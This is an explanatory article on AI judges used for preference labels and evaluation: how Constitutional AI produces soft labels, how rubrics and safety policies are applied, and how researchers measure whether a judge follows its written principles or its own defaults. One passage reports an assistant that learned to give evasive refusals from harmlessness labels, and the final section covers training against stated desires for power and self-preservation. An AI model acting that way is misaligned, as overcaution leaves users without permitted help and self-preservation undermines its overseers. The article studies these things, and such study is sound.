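# Do AI Judges Follow the Principles They Are Given, or Their Own Defaults?

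## AI judges, written principles and preference labels

An AI judge is a language model (a program that generates text by predicting which words come next) prompted to compare or score responses, usually ones written by another language model. In the most common arrangement, the judge receives a user's prompt, two candidate responses and a text that defines "better", and it returns "A" or "B". The term "written principles" covers any such defining text, whether it is a single criterion, a checklist, a company's safety rules or a list of ethical principles. A preference label is the record of which response won.

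Developers train models on preference labels, and researchers count the labels to decide which of two models is better. People used to do nearly all of this labeling. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard way to train on human labels, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. The designers merge the rankings where several people ranked the same output, then use them to build a reward model, which can score any response. They then adjust the original model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

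An AI judge can replace the annotators without changing the rest of the pipeline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists AI feedback among the standard parts of post-training. An AI judge is faster, and it also lets the developer write the objective down. If the developer then changes the text, the labels should change too.

### How Constitutional AI makes a label

The method comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They kept human labels for helpfulness and used a language model, which they called the feedback model, to produce the labels for harm. The only human guidance on harm was sixteen short principles and a few worked examples in the prompt. They say they chose the principles ad hoc, for research purposes.

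Before any labeling starts, the assistant uses the principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the rewrites. Labeling begins once that model has written two responses to each of a large set of prompts, most of them designed to draw out something harmful.

In an invented example, a user asks for help getting onto a neighbor's wifi. Response A says only "I can't help with that." Response B also declines, but it explains that breaking in would invade the neighbor's privacy and suggests asking for the password. The researchers draw one of the sixteen principles at random. In this example, the principle is to choose the less harmful response, whichever "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They build a multiple-choice question from the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B), and end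 it with "The answer is:". They put a few solved examples in the same format before the question.

Nobody needs the feedback model to write out a verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the researchers read off two of these, the one for (A) and the one for (B). Suppose they are 0.18 and 0.72, with the remaining 0.10 scattered over continuations that answer nothing. Dividing each by their sum gives

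$$p_A = \frac{0.18}{0.18+0.72} = 0.20, \qquad p_B = \frac{0.72}{0.18+0.72} = 0.80.$$

That pair of numbers is a soft label. A hard label would be 0 and 1, recording only that B won. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels and suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given an 80% probability turn out right about 80% of the time.

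Next comes the reward model, which Anthropic's papers call a preference model. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, who reused the procedure with other principles, spell out this step: the reward model scores each response on its own, and training pushes it to give the better one the higher score. In the usual form, the gap between the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ becomes a predicted probability that B wins, and the training loss (cross-entropy) measures how far this prediction lies from the label:

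$$\hat p_B = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}, \qquad L = -\left(p_A \ln(1-\hat p_B) + p_B \ln \hat p_B\right).$$

If the reward model initially gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.5, then $\hat p_B$ is about 0.38 and the loss is about 0.87. Training moves the scores until B leads by $\ln(0.80/0.20)$, about 1.39, where the loss reaches its minimum of about 0.50. With a hard label, the loss would keep falling as B's lead grew. The reward therefore reflects the feedback model's confidence as well as its choice.

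Bai and colleagues made 182,831 comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained one reward model on the mixture and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Neither step uses the sixteen principles directly, so they can influence the reward only through the labels.

In Bai and colleagues' procedure, each label is based on a single principle drawn at random from the constitution, and the reward model learns from the pooled labels. They report that drawing from many principles made the reward model more robust than using one throughout. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, instead had the feedback model compare each pair once per principle (toxicity, factuality, sycophancy and so on), trained a separate reward model for each, and combined their scores with a formula such as a weighted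 sum or a minimum. This requires more labels, but it lets a developer see what each principle contributes to the reward.

When the feedback model thinks step by step before it answers, it usually settles on an answer while reasoning, and the probabilities land close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped them to between 0.40 and 0.60. A probability of 0.97 for B becomes 0.60, and the score gap that training aims for shrinks from about 3.5 to about 0.4. Clamping preserves the winner but removes most of the information about how clearly it won.

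### Rubrics, constitutions and safety policies

A constitution is a list of general principles that applies to every prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, and it often belongs to one task only. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution as a prior over evaluation criteria, fixed before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric as the criteria that result from conditioning on the prompt. For example, "Choose the less harmful response" could appear in a constitution, while "Warns that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care" could appear only in a rubric for a question about headaches.

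Rubrics of this second kind can be long. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer, and to mark each item as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

A safety policy covers a narrower subject than a constitution, and it is usually used to classify content rather than rank it. It defines which content breaks the rules, and the judge decides whether a message does. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two open models for this purpose. The developer writes the policy and supplies it when using the model, which applies it to user messages, responses or whole chats. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* uses the phrase "bring-your-own-policy" for this arrangement. Two developers could give the same model contradictory policies, and each should get verdicts that follow their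 own.

AI judges also give their verdicts in different forms. In pairwise judging, the judge sees an instruction and two responses and picks one response, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) formalizes as a function. A judge can also grade a single response on a scale. For example, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for one integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. In per-criterion judging, the judge checks one response against one criterion at a time and returns pass or fail. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), this format removes the need to compare outputs directly or calibrate a numeric scale. Rubric scoring and pairwise comparison are the two dominant methods in benchmarking, according to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

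*EvoRubrics* (2026) sets out the common scheme for turning passes and fails into a score. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for undesirable properties, and a response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. Suppose a rubric for the headache question gives 5 points for listing the warning signs, 2 for asking about current medication and −4 for announcing a diagnosis. Response A lists the warning signs and announces a diagnosis, so it scores 1. Response B lists the warning signs and asks about medication, so it scores 7. If a developer needs a preference label, B is the preferred response, although the judge never compared the two.

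This changes where the judge's own leanings can affect the result. A pairwise judge weighs the criteria itself, and that weighing isn't visible. Even with the same rubric in its prompt, it might decide that a confident diagnosis is worth more than a question about medication. A per-criterion judge doesn't set the weights, but it still has to interpret every criterion, for example by deciding whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" counts as listing the warning signs.

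### Where a judge's preferences come from

Without the principle in the multiple-choice question about the wifi, the model still assigns some probability to (A) and some to (B), and the division still yields a label. That label is the judge's default verdict. Researchers sometimes prompt a judge this way on purpose. In the baseline setting of *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, the judge gets only the instruction and the two responses, with no criteria.

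Here, a "preference" is a regularity in what a model outputs. The term does not imply that the model wants anything, and Kundu and colleagues give the same caution about their work on the desires that models state. The regularity can only come from training, which for most judges happens in stages.

The bottom layer is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge body of human writing. Coyne notes that a model with no further training tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that such patterns can carry over into reward models. The researchers had ten open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest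 thing ever?" The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher ("love", "friends"), while the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher ("success", "capability"). The same split appeared in the pretrained models before any tuning, and it lasted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. One-word answers are a narrow test, and a reward model is not a prompted judge. But both are built from the same kind of pretrained network, so judges probably don't start out neutral.

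Tuning then adds some biases and removes others. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the proportion of biased answers from an open model, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 17.8% to 35.8% during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model trains on example conversations. Biases that persisted when the researchers reframed the question were more likely to match the pretrained model's answer, while those that disappeared were more likely to have come from the tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that instruction tuning consistently strengthened the cognitive biases of one model, T5-11B, but strengthened one bias and weakened two in another, OLMo-7B.

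Most judges have also gone through preference tuning, so they learned from existing preference labels before producing new ones. The simplest bias in those labels, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), is that longer responses are preferred too often, so a model trained on the data can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. How much of this bias a judge absorbs depends on its training, which may be why Skywork, one of the four judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), lacked the length bias of the other three.

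Safety training also creates habits, and Bai and colleagues traced one of them to their preference labels. Their earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The researchers had asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless response, and an evasive reply is about as harmless as a reply can be, so the reward model learned to favor evasion. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls such leanings in a judge "internal safety priors".

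A judge's training history could change its answer to the wifi question. The feedback model that Bai and colleagues used for their standard labels was a plain pretrained model, but Williams used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a finished assistant that had been through every layer of training. The principle about the wise and friendly person favors Response B, which explains itself, while a habit of treating the shortest refusal as the safest reply favors Response A. If the habit is strong enough, the probabilities might be 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B even with the principle in the prompt, and the reward model would learn to slightly favor the shorter refusal. Nothing in the finished dataset would look wrong, because the label would appear next to the principle as if the principle had produced it.

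It is fair to call this a fault in the label, given the label's purpose. Coyne describes several roles for human annotators, one of which is to extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. An annotator in that role who substitutes a personal view has made a mistake, even if the view is sensible. An AI judge with a constitution in its prompt has that role almost by definition. The practice has continued since 2022. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes Claude using the company's current constitution to rank possible responses, and those rankings can then be used to train later versions of Claude.

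When an AI judge's written principles conflict with its default preferences, its labels may follow either one. If they follow the defaults, a developer can rewrite a constitution and still train the next model toward the judge's old preferences, and a benchmark with a carefully drafted rubric can end up ranking models by how well they suit the judge.

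## What it means for a label to follow a default, and how that is measured

Researchers can tell whether a judge followed its written principles or its default only on items where the two lead to different verdicts. On other items, the judge produces the same label either way.

Three verdicts per item make this exact. For item $i$, let $d_i$ be the judge's default verdict, $r_i$ the verdict the principles require, and $y_i$ the verdict the judge gives with the principles in its prompt. The item is a conflict case if $d_i \neq r_i$. Writing $C$ for the set of conflict cases,

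$$\text{default-following rate} = \frac{\#\{i \in C : y_i = d_i\}}{\#C}.$$

On a conflict case, a judge that must pick A or B sides with either the written principles or its default. A rate of 0 therefore means that it followed the principles every time, and a rate of 1 means that it never did. The flip rate is instead the share of all items on which the verdict changes when the principles change (here, from none to some), whether or not the principles called for a change.

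In an invented example, a company has 1,000 pairs of responses to customer questions. Its rubric favors the more accurate response or, if both are equally accurate, the shorter one. The judge tends to prefer longer answers. On 850 pairs, the rubric requires the response the judge would pick without the rubric, and on the other 150 it requires the other response. With the rubric in its prompt, the judge switches to the required response on 50 of those 150 pairs, and its other verdicts stay the same.

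| | Pairs | Verdict matches the rubric | Verdict differs from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default and rubric agree | 850 | 850 | 0 |
| Conflict cases | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 50 |

The rubric required the judge to change 15% of its verdicts, and the judge changed 5%. It followed its default on 100 of the 150 conflict cases, or two thirds. Its agreement with the rubric was still 90%, which would probably satisfy a developer who checked only that number, but it would have been 85% if the judge had never seen the rubric.

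If the judge gives the shared verdict wherever its default and the rubric agree, then its agreement with the rubric equals $1 - cF$, where $c$ is the share of conflict cases and $F$ is the rate at which it follows its default on them. A judge with 90% agreement has followed its default on every conflict case if those cases make up 10% of the items, but on only 20% of them if they make up half. The agreement figure therefore says very little about how often the judge follows its default unless $c$ is also measured.

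The flip rate can also be misleading. A judge that changed 15% of its verdicts at random would flip exactly as often as the rubric required, but only about 22 of its 150 changes would fall on conflict cases. The rest would make correct verdicts wrong, and its agreement with the rubric would drop to about 75%.

### Why agreement with people does not settle the question

The standard way to validate a judge is to compare its verdicts with human labels. However, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites a recent analysis in which fewer than 8% of text-generation studies that used an AI judge explicitly checked it against human judgment.

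But a good result on this check doesn't show that the judge used its instructions. Alloula and colleagues point out that most evaluation schemes reward what a language model already learns in training, such as preferring clear responses to unclear ones and treating requests that incite harm as unsafe. A judge can therefore agree with human annotators while ignoring its instructions. Alloula and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the best judges did better with no task instructions or rubric, which suggests that those judges' accuracy didn't depend on the rubric.

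Correcting for chance doesn't help either. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement two raters would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The correction can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, partly on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot responses with expert preferences, and found that 85% raw agreement there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. But luck is the wrong baseline for the question of whether a judge followed its rubric. In the invented example, if A and B win equally often, kappa is 0.80 with the rubric and 0.70 without it, and both look respectable. Replacing $p_e$ with the 85% that the default achieves by itself gives $(0.90-0.85)/(1-0.85)$, or one third, which is exactly the share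 of conflict cases on which the judge followed the text.

Judges with similar accuracy can also make opposite kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models check answers to 600 hard exam questions, with the verified answer in the prompt, and varied the prompt's detail and the models' reasoning effort. All 60 combinations were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. But on the 124 items where the combinations agreed almost unanimously, some models made their few errors only by accepting wrong answers, and others only by rejecting right ones.

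### Other reasons a verdict may not match the principles

The judge in the invented example changed 5% of its verdicts when it received a rubric, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changes about that many when its input stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, with the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, set to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro still flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on one benchmark and 5.3% on another, although many people expect a temperature of zero to make verdicts repeatable. Across the four judges and their settings, the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, so one judge's noise rate is a poor guide to another's.

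The noise is not spread evenly across items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was about 40% on the items where its label ever changed. If all 150 conflict cases were close calls of this kind, reruns alone could change something like 60 labels, so 50 changes would not show that the judge followed the rubric. If the 5% noise were spread evenly, it would change only 7 or 8 of those labels, and 50 changes would still be a real effect of the rubric.

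Higher temperatures increase the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated pairwise verdicts at a temperature of 1.0 on 29 tasks and found mean flip rates near 14% for two judges, and a rate of 56% on one reasoning question. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three judges on MT-Bench gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

Rewording a prompt also changes verdicts. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's answer-checking task, changing how detailed the prompt was switched 2.5% of verdicts on average, and 17.5% on the 47 items they classed as ambiguous. Changing the judge model switched 4.1% on average and 36.5% on the ambiguous items. Changing only the reasoning effort switched 2.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the 2.5% is probably not all due to wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*,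 isolated the effect of wording better. They rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning and subtracted the flips that occurred when they reran the original. For four small judges, the remaining effect averaged between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts. Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front had the largest effect on three of the four, up to 9.1%.

Position bias is a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always picks the first response gives the same label with and without the rubric, so its default-following rate is 100%, even though it has no preference about the content. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins differed from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Repeat runs cannot catch this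 bias, because a biased judge may be very consistent. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had position bias above 0.10, but their reliability across runs was above 0.95.

A judge may also fail to understand the text or the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with clinician-written rubrics, and generated one response meant to satisfy each criterion and one meant to violate it. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have passed the first and failed the second, but it reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the generated responses may have missed their target. Still, a judge that can't tell when an ordinary criterion is met will also seem to ignore a changed criterion, and it would be a mistake to call that a preference.

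Wrong labels can also come from missing knowledge, and a researcher who sees only the labels could mistake them for disagreement with the policy. Alloula and colleagues split a safety verdict into two steps. The judge first estimates what a message is about and how severe it is, then applies the policy to that estimate. To test the first step, they wrote 194 prompts around slang and events from after July 2024, which most judges would not have seen in training. Briefly explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) by 0.06 on average, so some wrong verdicts came from not knowing a word.

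When the rubric and the default agree on an item, the label gives no evidence about which one the judge followed. For example, if a judge already prefers refusals that include an explanation and the rubric asks for them, then $d_i = r_i = y_i$ and the item is not a conflict case. The label is correct under the current rubric, but it doesn't show whether the judge would follow a revised one.

Other rubrics don't determine a verdict. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a language model can silently pick one of a term's several legitimate readings. "Harmful", for instance, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. In a pairwise comparison, the judge has to answer A or B even when the principles don't favor either, as when a rubric asks for brevity and completeness without ranking them. In the notation above, $r_i$ then has no value, so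 the item can't be a conflict case and the verdict can't be disobedience. The judge's default probably still decides the verdict. The paper uses the phrase "normative smuggling" for the further problem that the model's own criteria replace the user's reasons while the result looks neutral. Researchers should count these items separately, because adding them to the conflict cases would treat a gap in the rubric as disobedience by the judge.

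### Four ways to test a judge

The simplest design is to remove the principles and see which verdicts change. It is the only one of the four that measures $d_i$ directly, so it shows how much the principles affect the verdicts. It doesn't show whether the changes are correct unless the researchers also know $r_i$. A lack of change is also hard to interpret, because another part of the prompt may be guiding the verdict. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), removing the criteria and score levels had no measurable effect on twelve judges as long as the official answer stayed in the prompt. When the answer was also removed, every judge's grades moved further from those the full rubric had produced. Someone who ran only the first comparison might have concluded that the judges ignored their instructions, when they were relying heavily on one part of them, the official answer.

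Reversing a criterion, say from "choose the more concise response" to "choose the less concise response", avoids the problem of agreement with the default. When two responses clearly differ in concision, the default can match only one version of the criterion and must conflict with the other. The required flip rate on such pairs is therefore 100%, whatever the default is. Bagaria and colleagues also tried this, and their judge usually kept its original verdict. Some of that is likely due to poor comprehension, given how the judge handled reversed responses.

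Another weakness of reversal is that it often produces instructions no sensible developer would write. A judge that refuses to reward a medical answer for omitting an emergency warning may still follow an unusual but reasonable rubric. The reversed rubric must also be a true opposite of the original. If only one line of a long rubric is reversed, the remaining lines may still favor the original verdict.

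Replacing one plausible policy with another is closer to what developers do. Researchers keep the message fixed and swap in a policy that draws the line elsewhere. Alloula and colleagues call the share of verdicts that flip "steerability". This should be reported alongside how many flips the new policy required, since two policies can give the same answer on most messages. When Weng and colleagues swapped a strict policy for a lenient one, judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. This is good evidence that the judges responded to the policy, but it doesn't establish that they changed the right verdicts, because a judge that became more lenient in general would produce the same pattern. Checking that requires a correct label for every item under both policies.

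Weng and colleagues paired this swap with the rewrites that preserved the policy's meaning, and each test can catch a failure that the other misses. A judge that ignores the policy scores perfectly on the rewrites because its verdicts never change, while a judge that changes its verdicts after any edit does well on the swap if the changes happen to go in the expected direction.

Finally, researchers can hold the rubric fixed and vary the response. They can pad it without adding content, tidy its formatting, or compare responses by different authors that satisfy the same criteria. This design can identify what the default consists of, which the other three cannot. But a judge that favors long answers when the rubric doesn't mention length might still obey a rubric that asks for short ones. The results also depend on the rubric. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length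 and verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), but they used a single pairwise rubric and compared unmodified responses.

Researchers must also vary the feature they want to draw conclusions about. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's task, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were cases where it accepted a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all of the answers, so they raise the possibility of something like self-preference. But with only one model writing answers, nobody can tell whether Gemini 3.7 Flash is lenient toward a related model or toward every model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that researchers had documented self-preference in pairwise comparison and numeric grading, but no one had systematically checked whether it also occurs when judges assess one criterion at a time.

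### What a good test has to control

Repeat runs are needed first, because every flip rate includes some verdicts that would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Weng and colleagues ran the identical prompt three times and subtracted the rate of disagreement between runs from the flip rate under each rewrite. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts under the rewrites that kept the policy's meaning, which would have made it look like the least stable of the four small judges. But it also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the prompt was identical. The excess was 1.1%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

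The correction can also show that a judge follows its rubric less faithfully than its raw agreement suggests. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria the same but reversed the numbers, so "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". If a judge follows the words, its new score should match the original after being subtracted from 6. On a set of 1,600 summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave matching scores 80.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 81.9%, so the two appear equally faithful. But when the rubric was unchanged, Gemma matched its own earlier score 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversing the numbers therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4. Agreement fell by more than 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark they tested.

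The default verdict should also be measured with each pair in both orders. If the winner changes with the order, the judge has no stable default on that pair, and the pair should not count as a conflict case. Ayyagari found that one judge's run-to-run flip rate was nearly identical in the two orders (2.86% and 2.89%), so controlling for noise does not by itself control for position.

Researchers have to verify that the edited principles have the intended meaning. For their equivalent rewrites, Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare the old and new policy on six points, such as scope, exceptions and the default rule, and accepted a rewrite only if all three found every point unchanged. About 97% passed the first time. For reversals, annotators should confirm that the target criterion flipped and nothing else changed. Bagaria and colleagues had a small language model, Mistral-7B,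 write their reversed criteria and then did a manual qualitative check, which is a weaker guarantee. Researchers should also check that a judge passes the ordinary version of a criterion before drawing strong conclusions from its failure on the reversed one.

The required verdict $r_i$ has to come from people applying the principles or from a rule that a program can check, such as a word limit. A vote among AI judges won't do, because judges can share a default. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that this limits their own accuracy figures, since they labeled most items by the consensus of the judges under test. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied how far a panel's agreement can be trusted. For two of their benchmarks, they tested each judge on each item under six conditions, combining both response orders with three wordings of the rubric. They then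 modeled each judge's confidence as a sum of effects from the item, the judge and the condition, which let them separate a shift shared by the whole panel from a shift specific to one judge. On one item from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot responses, all 17 judges chose the same response, but the human label favored the other. The panel's preference on that item was also among the most sensitive in the dataset to response order.

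## Labels when the principles are removed or replaced

If an AI judge relies on its rubric, removing the rubric from its prompt should make it agree less with people who scored the same texts using that rubric. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluator* with seven models and eight public datasets, which include news summaries, short stories, conversations and step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems. People had already scored these texts on 34 criteria, such as fluency and logical correctness, and the researchers took the rubrics from the guidelines that came with the scores.

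The researchers wrote prompts at three levels of detail. In the simplest, they asked only for a quality score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The second added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality", without explaining it. The third also defined the criterion and described what each score meant, so that a story "full of absurd things" would get a 1. Each judge scored each text 20 times, and the researchers compared the average with the human score. In the table below, 1 means that a judge's scores rise and fall exactly in step with the human scores, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

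| Judge | Quality score only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The best judges still did better with some instruction. Naming the criterion raised the correlation by about 0.04 to 0.05 for every judge except Mistral. The rest of the rubric added only 0.001 for GPT-4-Turbo. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that the model's prior knowledge of a criterion like coherence already matched what the annotators meant. The two smaller models at the bottom of the table gained more than 0.05 from the definitions and score levels, while Phi-3 got worse.

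The results also varied widely between criteria. On harmlessness, the average correlation across judges rose from 0.486 to 0.749 when the prompt named the criterion and to 0.928 with the full rubric. It fell from 0.454 to 0.330 on metacognition and rose from 0.193 to 0.340 on one set of stories with unusual criteria. The harmlessness figures probably come from very few items, since another measure in the study correlated perfectly with the human ratings there, which is implausible on a large sample.

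Perplexity, the other measure, is how surprising a model finds a text. Text with low perplexity resembles what the model would write itself, and measuring it requires no instructions. Perplexity tracked the human scores slightly better than Mistral's full-rubric verdicts did (0.324 against 0.311). The gap was wider for Prometheus-2, a model tuned for evaluation (0.333 against 0.266). On criteria about how well a text is written, perplexity averaged 0.51 and prompted judges averaged 0.44. A judge that only rewarded familiar-looking text would therefore have looked fairly competent on these datasets.

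All the judges are old. GPT-4-Turbo is the January 2024 version, so it was over a year old when Murugadoss and colleagues published the final paper in April 2025. Newer judges might follow a detailed rubric better, or they might need it even less.

### No constitution, or an irrelevant one

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison with pairwise verdicts. A language model is given two responses and a label showing which one was preferred, and it proposes principles that could explain the choice. The researchers merge near-duplicate principles, check how often each one picks the labelled winner, and keep the best few as a constitution. A judge given this constitution then labels pairs, and the score is the share of the original labels it reproduces.

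For comparison, they ran the same judge without a constitution, though GPT-4o's prompt still included an instruction to rank the responses "from a human perspective". On AlpacaEval, a set of human-labeled pairs, GPT-4o reproduced 72.6% of the labels without a constitution and 68.5% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 64.9% without one and 67.4% with one. These gaps are small, given that each figure is an average over six runs with 65 test pairs.

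The slight loss for GPT-4o may come from the prompt, which required the judge to follow the rules wherever they applied and choose at random elsewhere. The judge was therefore not allowed to use its own sense of quality on pairs the constitution doesn't cover. Findeis and colleagues offer a related explanation, that GPT-4o focused on a few short rules when it would otherwise have taken a more nuanced view.

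The constitution mattered much more when the labels expressed arbitrary tastes. The researchers made 30 pairs whose labels favored cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 37.8% of these labels without a constitution and 86.7% with one. They tested the model on the same pairs they had used to derive the constitution, so the result shows that a judge can apply such rules when it has them, but is little evidence of how well the rules generalize.

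Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, reused the cats-and-dogs constitution for a different purpose. They gave it to a judge whose task had nothing to do with cats, and compared the result with constitutions extracted from the relevant data. They had three datasets:

- **Human labels.** 500 test pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where crowdworkers had chosen the less harmful response.
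- **Filtered ratings.** 500 test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. They kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.
- **Synthetic labels.** For 50 test pairs, GPT-4o rewrote a rejected response to satisfy one of five principles from Bai and colleagues' constitution, and the rewrite counted as the winner.

| Labels reproduced | Unrelated constitution | Original extraction method | Improved method 1 | Improved method 2 |
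|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 56.6% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |
| Filtered ratings | 46.95% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Synthetic labels | 62.5% | 92% | 94% | 93% |

Henneking and Beger use the label "Baseline" for the original extraction method, which is the algorithm of Findeis and colleagues. None of the columns shows a judge without a constitution, though the label is easy to misread that way.

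On the human labels, rules about cats did almost as well as rules extracted from the data. This is only weak evidence that the judge ignored its constitution, because the labels are a poor target. Henneking and Beger note that the two responses in a pair often differ so subtly that even people struggle to guess which one won. No constitution scored above 61%, so a good one had little room to stand out. With 500 pairs, each figure also has a standard error of about two points, and the gap between 56.6% and 60.75% is only about twice that.

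The result on the filtered ratings suggests the opposite. One response in each pair had a much higher rating, so a judge using its own idea of quality would probably have picked the winner most of the time. But with the unrelated constitution, the judge did no better than chance. Henneking and Beger had told it to set aside any judgment beyond the rules, and apparently it mostly did. Testing a judge with an irrelevant constitution is therefore different from testing it with none, because an irrelevant constitution can suppress the judge's default.

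On the synthetic pairs, the judge didn't suppress it completely and still chose the winner 62.5% of the time. Henneking and Beger suspect that the judge had trouble choosing openly harmful responses whatever the rules were. With only 50 pairs, the result could also be partly chance.

Findeis and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini as a judge with no constitution on 1,000 test pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. It reproduced fewer of the human labels than the judge given extracted principles, so the constitution had some effect on human-labeled data too.

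### One general principle in place of many specific ones

In 2023, Kundu and colleagues made the cleanest early comparison between two constitutions. They wrote four principles for each of five worrying traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and trained a reward model on labels that a feedback model made with these principles. The feedback model then relabeled the same pairs of responses with nine principles that all express the idea of doing what is best for humanity. One of them is "Which response from the AI assistant is less existentially risky for the human race?" They trained a second reward model on the new labels. The prompts, responses and feedback model stayed the same, so any difference between the two reward models had to come from the principles.

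The researchers tested the reward models on nine sets of questions about such traits, each with a harmless and a risky answer. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. They did worst on a stated desire for self-identity, where the reward model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. That may be because it isn't obvious why an AI system that insists on its own identity is bad for humanity. The general principles did better on ordinary harmfulness, which the researchers measured on 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had all agreed.

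The labels therefore did depend on the text, in directions that make sense given what each text covers. But nine vague principles can only come close to twenty specific ones if the feedback model already connects traits like power-seeking with harm to humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues of the study that a model fills in the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data, and that developers may not be able to tell which perspectives it favors until after deployment. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback, that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

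The comparison didn't include a reward model trained on labels made with no principle, so it can't show how much of the general constitution's success came from its words and how much the feedback model would have achieved without them. The feedback model was also a plain pretrained model rather than a finished assistant.

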